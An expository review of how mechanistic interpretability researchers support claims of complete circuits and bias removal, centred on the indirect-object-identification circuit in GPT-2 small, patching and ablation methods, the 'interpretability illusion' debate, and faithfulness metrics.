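# Evidence for claims of complete circuits and bias removal in mechanistic interpretability

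## Circuits, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the field studies features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a person can recognise and that the network encodes in its internal values (its activations). A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. Yao and Prakash (2024) write in *Circuit Discovery* that work before 2022 mostly examined particular features or neurons, and that in 2022 a few papers set out to trace the entire circuit behind a task.

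### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT and most other language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position, and researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Both kinds of component add their output to the stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

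$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP.

An MLP works on the vector at a single position. An attention head, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, takes in the vectors at its own position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream at its own position. A name near the start of a sentence can therefore affect the model's choice of word at the end only through attention heads. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

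The model can therefore be drawn as a graph. A node is a component, usually a head or an MLP, though some researchers use whole layers or single neurons. An edge connects one node's output to another node's input. Because every component adds its output to a shared sum, which is the input to later layers, the full graph has an edge from each node to every node in later layers. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes it impractical to test each path separately.

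A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. They choose what counts as a node, and that choice limits what the circuit can explain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which consists of 26 attention heads. The main experiments did not intervene on MLPs, so the paper's account covers only attention heads.

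### Indirect object identification

That circuit concerns a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, while the subject, "John", appears twice. A simple rule solves every example: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects.

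They ran these prompts through GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and scored it mainly by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56. At that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

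That last figure ignores every token except the two names, so it is not ordinary accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, let the model choose from its whole vocabulary and got 92% on their version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set of prompts. GPT-2 small can do IOI, but how well depends on the prompts and the scoring.

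Logit difference became the usual measure partly because it cancels the effect of any component that raises both names equally, such as one that only promotes names in general (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of different components roughly add up. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can grow either because the logit for "Mary" rose or because the logit for "John" fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately as well.

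To find out which parts of the model perform the task, an experimenter needs to compare the original prompt, called the clean prompt, with a corrupted one. The corrupted prompt keeps the sentence structure but uses three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

Other corruptions expose different components. Suppose the second prompt were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Comparing it with the clean prompt reveals components whose output depends on *which* name repeats. The comparison would miss components that only detect that *some* name repeats, because their output would be the same on both prompts. The three-name prompt reveals both kinds of component. Mueller and colleagues say that the choice of second prompt largely defines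 the task under study.

### One patching experiment, run by run

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. The example below patches the output of a single attention head at the last token position. Its logit differences are invented, and each is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

The first forward pass uses the clean prompt and gives a logit difference of 4.0. The second uses the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter saves the chosen head's output. This prompt does not contain "Mary" or "John", so suppose the difference is 0.0. The third pass uses the clean prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the head's output with the saved one and lets all later components run as usual. If the result is 2.8, patching this head has lowered the logit difference by 1.2, or 30% of the gap between the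 clean and corrupted runs. A full experiment repeats the third pass for all 144 heads, often at several token positions, and averages over many pairs of prompts.

The third pass can also run the corrupted prompt and insert the head's output from the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They call the reverse, inserting the corrupted output into the clean run, noising, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

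| Prompt | Head's output comes from | Logit difference (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean | clean run | 4.0 |
| corrupted | corrupted run | 0.0 |
| clean | corrupted run (noising) | 2.8 |
| corrupted | clean run (denoising) | 0.5 |

Noising the head gives an effect of 1.2, while denoising it gives an effect of 0.5. This difference makes sense if the head works together with another one. If the behaviour needs both heads A *and* B, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A *or* B is enough, corrupting A alone does no harm, and restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. Patching one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism.

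Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap a formula. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ with the head's output taken from prompt $q$, where $c$ is clean and $x$ is corrupted. The interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(x,c) - Y(c,x) + Y(x,x)$$

which in the example is $4.0 - 0.5 - 2.8 + 0.0 = 0.7$, exactly the difference between the two effects. It measures how much the head's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. In real models it is large enough to change which heads look important. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by both methods, the rankings correlated at 0.919 if the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names, and at 0.509 if it used three new ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium, with new names, the correlation fell to 0.15.

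Patching a node changes what every later component receives. Edge patching sends the replaced output to one chosen component, while all the others receive the original. Path patching extends this to chosen routes through the graph, so researchers can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head. With all three methods, a result concerns the difference between the prompts used, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalizing it to the model's behavior on other text.

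### Three kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation to remove what it contributes. Kinds of ablation differ in the replacement value, and so in what they remove. For example, a head's output might always contain a fixed offset and, on IOI prompts, also contain a signal that a name comes next and which name it is.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which also removes the offset and can cause damage unrelated to IOI. Wang and colleagues observe that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant. They found the results of zero ablation noisy.

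Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set, so the imagined head would lose the name but keep the other two parts. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name repeats, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, and did this separately for each template to preserve the grammar. An average can also be a value that the model never produces. Rai and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a component's activations lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre.

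Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. This is the noising run described above, and Miller and colleagues use "activation patching" and "resample ablation" as synonyms. It removes the information that differs between the two prompts and keeps what they share. The inserted value is one the model really produces, but it also adds new information. The head might now promote "Nora", for example, and some of the change in output may come from that instead of from the loss of "Mary".

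### Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders

Patching locates a component but does not show what its activation represents. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the model's activations. For IOI, a researcher could collect activations at the last position, label each prompt by whether a name repeats, train the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Rai and colleagues stress that probing results are correlations.

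Steering adds a vector $v$, called a steering direction, to the residual stream while the model runs. The activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the activations over prompts with some property and subtracting the average over prompts without it. If the first set contains biographies of women and the second contains biographies of men, adding $v$ might make "she" more likely as the next word, and subtracting it might make "he" more likely. A very large $\alpha$ pushes the activations far from anything that ordinary text produces, and the output may then change simply because the model has stopped working properly.

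A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find features without starting from a list of properties. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models encode more features than they have dimensions. An SAE is a separate network that converts an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers, called latents, $f(h) = g(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}f(h) + b_{dec}$. In the basic version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(h)\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many latents active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable thing, which a person can name by reading the text that activates it most. Latents are popular, but it is not settled whether they are better units than neurons. Mueller and colleagues tested how well various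 methods find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. SAE latents did no better than plain neurons, and a supervised method did best.

### Two claims

Researchers use experiments like these to support two much larger claims. One is "this is the whole circuit", which implies that the model uses no components outside the researcher's list for the task. Wang and colleagues say such knowledge would help people to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and to find and fix errors. A developer who accepted the claim for IOI would look for the cause of a wrong name among the listed components and expect a repair there to hold. An auditor could stop after inspecting those components. If the evidence is only that patching one head lowers the logit difference by 1.2, the developer has a good place to start looking, but the auditor has no reason to ignore the other 143 heads.

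The other claim is "the bias is gone". For example, a classifier that predicts professions from biographies may have learned to use gender to tell nurses from professors. Someone intervenes on its internals, perhaps with SHIFT, a method that ablates SAE latents a person judges irrelevant to the task, and the classifier then does better on male nurses. If it no longer depends on gender, the developer can use it on biographies from a new source with a different balance of men and women, and gender won't affect the predictions. But one improved score doesn't establish this. The classifier may still infer gender from first names or the mention of a women's college, and an auditor would want to test those cues before approving it.

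## What a perturbation, a feature and a circuit each show

The claim that a researcher has found the whole circuit is much stronger than the claim that an intervention reduced the logit difference, and several claims lie in between. They differ in how much they imply about the unmodified model, which runs without any patching.

### From a changed output to a known algorithm

The weakest claim is that a perturbation changes the output. This describes a modified model, and implies only that some later computation in the unmodified model is sensitive to the value the researcher altered. For example, zero-ablating a head may ruin GPT-2 small's answers on IOI only because it removes the head's constant offset, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input, including which name repeats.

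The claim that a feature tracks a property describes the unmodified model. It means that, on ordinary inputs, some activation varies with the property, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Probes provide this kind of evidence. The claim needs no perturbation, so it doesn't strictly build on the previous one, and it doesn't imply that the activation affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found an extreme case in GPT-2 small. Activations along one direction inside the layer 8 MLP separate the two name orders well, but the MLP's next matrix maps that direction to zero, so changing the activation along it had no effect.

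A researcher who claims that a feature affects the output has to show that the activation tracks the property and that the model's answer depends on the activation. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that tracks name order. Replacing its value with the value from a prompt with the opposite order made the model predict the wrong name 74.8% of the time. This is good evidence for a feature, but the feature is far from sufficient for the task because it carries only the position of the repeated name. Other parts of the model have to compute that position and then retrieve the right name.

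Effects of features are easy to mismeasure in both directions. A second route to the same answer can hide them, just as it can hide the effect of a head. SAE latents add another problem, because an SAE rebuilds the activation imperfectly. An experimenter who edits a latent and passes the rebuilt activation on to the model has therefore changed two things at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a fix, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

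$$h' = h + W_{dec}(f' - f)$$

where $f$ holds the original latents and $f'$ the edited ones. The part of $h$ that the SAE failed to capture then stays in place.

The next claim is that a set of parts suffices, meaning that the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything else. Faithfulness scores measure this. A high score implies that the model contains a working mechanism for the task, but not that it relies on that mechanism alone. If either of two heads can supply the name, a circuit with only one of them may reproduce the model's answers perfectly while leaving out the other, which the model also uses.

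The strongest claim is that the circuit is complete and that the researcher knows its algorithm, meaning what each part computes and how the parts work together. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an undated online guide to judging claims in the field, separates a component's identity from its role. Ablation can show that a head belongs to the IOI circuit, but calling it a "name mover" is a further hypothesis that needs its own evidence, such as weights with the structure that copying names would require.

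Researchers can disagree about which algorithm even a small model uses. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of network carries out operations from group theory. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

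### A patch that works by the wrong route

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by finding a direction that tracks the property, patching it, and checking whether the output changes as expected. Makelov and colleagues showed that this test can go wrong even when the output changes exactly as expected, although the claim looks like the easiest of these to test.

Their case concerns subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on prompts A and B, and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B gives

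$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Researchers rarely know $v$ in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to look for a direction that, when patched, produces the output the researcher wants. DAS optimizes only for that output, so it may find a direction that produces it through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

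For example, suppose a network with three hidden units takes a number $x$, computes $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The unit $h_1$ tracks the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

We now run the network on the input 1 and patch in the component along $v = (\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, 0)$ from a run on the input 5. This direction mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one and leaves out $h_3$.

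1. The hidden activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ for the input 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ for the input 5.
2. Their values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$, a difference of $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Multiplying that difference by $v$ gives $(2, 2, 0)$, so the patched activation is $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, but $h_3$ still holds 1. The patch read the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$, which can't affect the output, and wrote half of it into $h_2$, which never varies unless it is patched. Patching $h_1$ alone would leave the output at 1, and so would patching $h_2$ alone, because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs.

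Each MLP in GPT-2 small has a hidden layer of 3,072 values, which a matrix then compresses to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no influence on anything later. In the IOI circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and name mover heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP is between these two groups of heads.

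Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that MLP's hidden layer and on the residual stream just after it. They split each direction DAS found into a disconnected part and a remainder, and patched along the remainder alone. The table shows the fraction of the logit difference that each patch removed and how often the patched model predicted the wrong name. A fraction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

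| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, remainder only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| residual direction, remainder only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half the logit difference, while patching the entire hidden layer slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, but this comparison depends on the earlier circuit analysis. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever three of the name mover heads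 cannot read.

The MLP direction also worked on names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen, so it wasn't just fitted to particular prompts. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, DAS could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such directions reflect something the MLP learned to do.

The same mechanism undermines some claims about where models store facts. A rank-one edit, a small change to an MLP's output matrix, can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues later showed that in layers 20 to 35 a popular kind of rank-one edit closely resembles an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without its disconnected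 part. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can be made to produce "Rome", but not that it stored "Paris".

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

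Their example is $h_3$ in the toy network, which is supposed to be the *right* direction. It is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which is disconnected because its two changes cancel in the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. This removes four fifths of the effect, so $h_3$ looks like an illusion too.

But this result depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Patching along the rescaled remainder gives exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse for it. The illusory direction also passes. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and both remainders point along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's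 MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so remainders there can point in different directions, and the contrast in the table doesn't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues also make a point that doesn't depend on the toy example. Real inputs can produce activations with components in the disconnected dimensions, so a good direction may have a disconnected part, and finding one is not evidence of an illusion. The evidence against the MLP direction is that its effect depends mostly on its disconnected part.

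The two groups also interpret the 4.2% differently. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right, and Wu and colleagues count a patch that flips so few of them as a failure to find anything. They object to measuring success by the fraction of the logit difference removed, because lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference without changing the model's answer. The example is correct, but GPT-2 small gives the right name a much higher probability to begin with, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers the odds on that name from roughly 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

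The criticism is stronger for the experiment about facts. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds Geiger as an author and concedes that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

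Neither group believes that GPT-2 small keeps the name order in its layer 8 MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same numbers, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. The remaining disagreement is partly about what the parts of a model are. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the toy network's hidden layer turns the illusory direction into an ordinary unit that carries the input. Calling the direction illusory assumes that the original units, or in GPT-2 the boundaries between heads and MLPs, are meaningful. One could instead say that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because, by their argument, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

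### Identification assumptions

The patch's output of 5 supports the claim that this direction carries the input, but only if the patch didn't switch on a route that is normally idle. This is an identification assumption. If it is false, the measurement is still correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that mechanistic interpretability papers should state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims.

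They list three assumptions for activation patching. Circuit completeness means the chosen components account for every pathway behind the behaviour. Pathway exclusivity means the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and this assumption fails in the toy network. Metric sufficiency means the measured quantity reflects the behaviour. On IOI, for instance, the logit difference could be large even if the model's top choice was "the".

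Lin and Liu attach these assumptions to the method, but which ones matter depends on the claim. Circuit completeness is needed to claim that no other head matters, but not to claim only that a particular head affects the answer.

An SAE should meet four conditions. Its latents should match the features the model uses, rather than being one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Each latent should not break down into simpler units, and each should stand for a single concept. The SAE should also capture every feature that matters to the behaviour.

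Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, and that the larger SAE's latents could break down into combinations of the smaller one's. An inventory that changes with the size of the SAE can't simply be a list of the model's own features. Steering with a latent doesn't resolve this problem, because it may show that the latent affects the output, but a latent that mixes three concepts could do that too.

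### What the audits found

Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues, to see how often researchers state these assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The other four stated none. Lin and Liu found that five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions, and that three more partly did so. They picked the papers deliberately and one person classified them all, so they make no claim about how common the problem is in the field.

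In a second audit, two coders independently reviewed 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section in any of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper. The design therefore almost guaranteed the zero out of 30, so it adds very little to the zero out of ten.

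The coders also gave the same label for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu say this strengthens their case, because clear statements would be easy to recognise. It could also mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts don't contain the answer. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

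Some of their descriptions of individual papers are wrong or unfair. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the worry about dormant pathways, but Makelov and colleagues raised that worry a year after the IOI paper. They also say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only driver of the effect, but Makelov and colleagues split the direction in two to find out where the effect came from. The longer 2023 version also states one of its own assumptions, that model components are meaningful units, and responds to an objection to it.

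This doesn't refute the basic argument, since a causal conclusion needs assumptions whether or not they appear in 30 abstracts. But the audits are weak evidence about what researchers do.

### Proposals for reporting claims

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would

- state in the abstract whether they claim causation or only association
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim
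- list their assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each
- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible counterexample for each core assumption
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

The rule would have worked well for the MLP direction. An author who had to write "the patch does not activate a dormant pathway", and then test it, might well have thought of patching without the disconnected part. But the rule has an obvious loophole, because it exempts papers that describe their findings without causal language. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate.

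Lan and colleagues (June 2026) focus more on what happens after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and where good practices gradually become shared guidelines. A further system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their example guidelines include using several kinds of corrupted prompt and checking that the method finds nothing in a random model. They leave the detailed rules to the community and don't intend the examples as a definitive checklist. The dispute over the MLP direction shows why a running record would be useful. The original result, the objection and the concession about overfitting are in three separate documents, and a reader of the first would not learn of the other two. The platform would depend on voluntary contributions.

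In a table in their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence as weak, moderate or stronger for each of four kinds of claim about SAE features: what a feature means, what it predicts, what role it plays in the model's computation, and whether it helps to control the model.

A change in behaviour without proper controls is weak evidence for a claim about a feature's role. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and stronger evidence includes tests for alternative pathways. By this standard, the patch along the MLP direction would count as moderate evidence at first, but the claim would fail when someone checked for another pathway. The survey uses this case as a warning. It also notes that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the claim about its role is false, so a single grade for a whole paper would be misleading.

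The survey's table has no row for the claim that a circuit is complete. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* comes closer to covering this claim. It advises researchers to write "a circuit faithful to" a behaviour under a named procedure, and to avoid "the circuit" unless they have tried at least two procedures with different assumptions and reported how far the results overlap.

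## Faithfulness: does the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour?

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating the rest of the model and calculating a faithfulness score. The best-known score is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit. Several later papers have used the same circuit to test how informative such scores are.

### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

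Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With path patching, they looked for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that change what those heads attend to, and so on towards the input. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes. On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit is supposed to work like this:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. *Induction heads* supply the same information by a different route. They attend to the token just after the first "John", where *previous token heads* have written that the token before it was "John".
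2. At the last token, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and carry this information to the end of the sentence. Their output makes the heads in the next step attend less to "John".
3. Three *name mover heads*, also at the last token, now attend mostly to "Mary". They raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong. The last class, eight *backup name mover heads*, takes over when someone ablates the ordinary name movers.

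The evidence for these roles is uneven. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also changed the prompts to see what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and found that the position of the first "John" matters more than the name itself. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they list several checks that they skipped for lack of time.

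### Where the 87% comes from

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model over IOI prompts, and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |3.56 - 3.10| = 0.46$$

The same result can be written as the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\% = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \times 100\% \approx 87\%$$

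With a logit difference of 3.10, "Mary" is about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model.

To compute $F(C)$, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using the three-name averages. The circuit specifies the token positions where each head matters, so they also ablated the circuit's heads at all other positions. They left all the MLPs running. In a separate check, ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those MLPs at once left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

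### Two ways to average

The percentage above divides one average by another. A researcher could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. These sound like the same thing, but they can give wildly different answers. Here are three prompts with invented logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a percentage of full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
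| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.03 | 2.00 | 392% |

The ratio of the averages is $2.00/2.03$, or 98%. The average of the ratios is 392%, almost entirely because of the third prompt. The full model barely distinguishes the two names on that prompt, so dividing by 0.1 turns a moderate error into a huge percentage.

I would not trust either number here.

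The circuit's logit difference is 1.0 too low on one prompt and 0.9 too high on another, and these errors nearly cancel in the 98% figure. The average absolute error is 0.63, or 31% of the full model's average logit difference.

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues calculated the average of ratios for the same circuit, the score was substantially higher. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

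### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment, apart from how the researcher scores the output.

| Choice | Options include | Test of the IOI circuit by Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How finely to divide the model | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, SAE latents | heads |
| What to ablate | nodes, edges, whole paths | nodes |
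| What value to insert | zero, mean, activation from another prompt, noise | mean |
| Which token positions to treat separately | none, or those named in the circuit | those named in the circuit |
| Direction | remove the clean signal, or restore it in a corrupted run | remove |
| Which set to change | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier papers, no two had made the same six methodological choices. Some of the differences are easy to overlook. For example, when researchers test a circuit by denoising, the restored signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

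Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices while keeping the IOI circuit fixed. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also lowered the score. The score rose with the number of three-name prompts used to calculate the mean.

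Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit using edges and token positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges at specific token positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%. The parts of the model outside the circuit must therefore, on balance, reduce the logit difference when they run normally, and the circuit doesn't account for this.

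Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. Prompts that begin with the repeated name scored differently from prompts that begin with the other name, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, as in the invented example. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

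They found similar problems in two other circuits. One, in a small attention-only model, completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Its score was much better when edges were ablated with means than with resampled activations. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in an open language model called Pythia 2.8B. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves about 33% of answers correct, the same as random guessing. Resample-ablating it leaves 0% correct, because the inserted activations come from an athlete who plays a different sport and push the model towards a wrong answer. The baseline for the score therefore depends on the type of ablation. The researchers who described this circuit were trying to locate factual recall, not to find every part involved, so a low score doesn't refute their claim.

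### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether these disagreements would disappear if the true circuit were known. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the model's algorithm is known in advance.

Their example, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model uses one MLP and one attention head. The head receives the MLP's output and also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses that edge only for the position of each token.

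Whether that edge belongs in the circuit depends on how we ablate it. If we resample-ablate it, we replace its value with the value from another input. The first token is still first and the second is still second, so the head receives the same positions and the output doesn't change. By this test the edge is superfluous. But if we zero-ablate it, the head loses the positions and the model breaks, which implies that the edge is necessary.

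This had already caused a misleading result. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues evaluated three automatic methods for finding circuits and counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. But the methods used or approximated resample ablation, which can't detect that edge, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct circuit and adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

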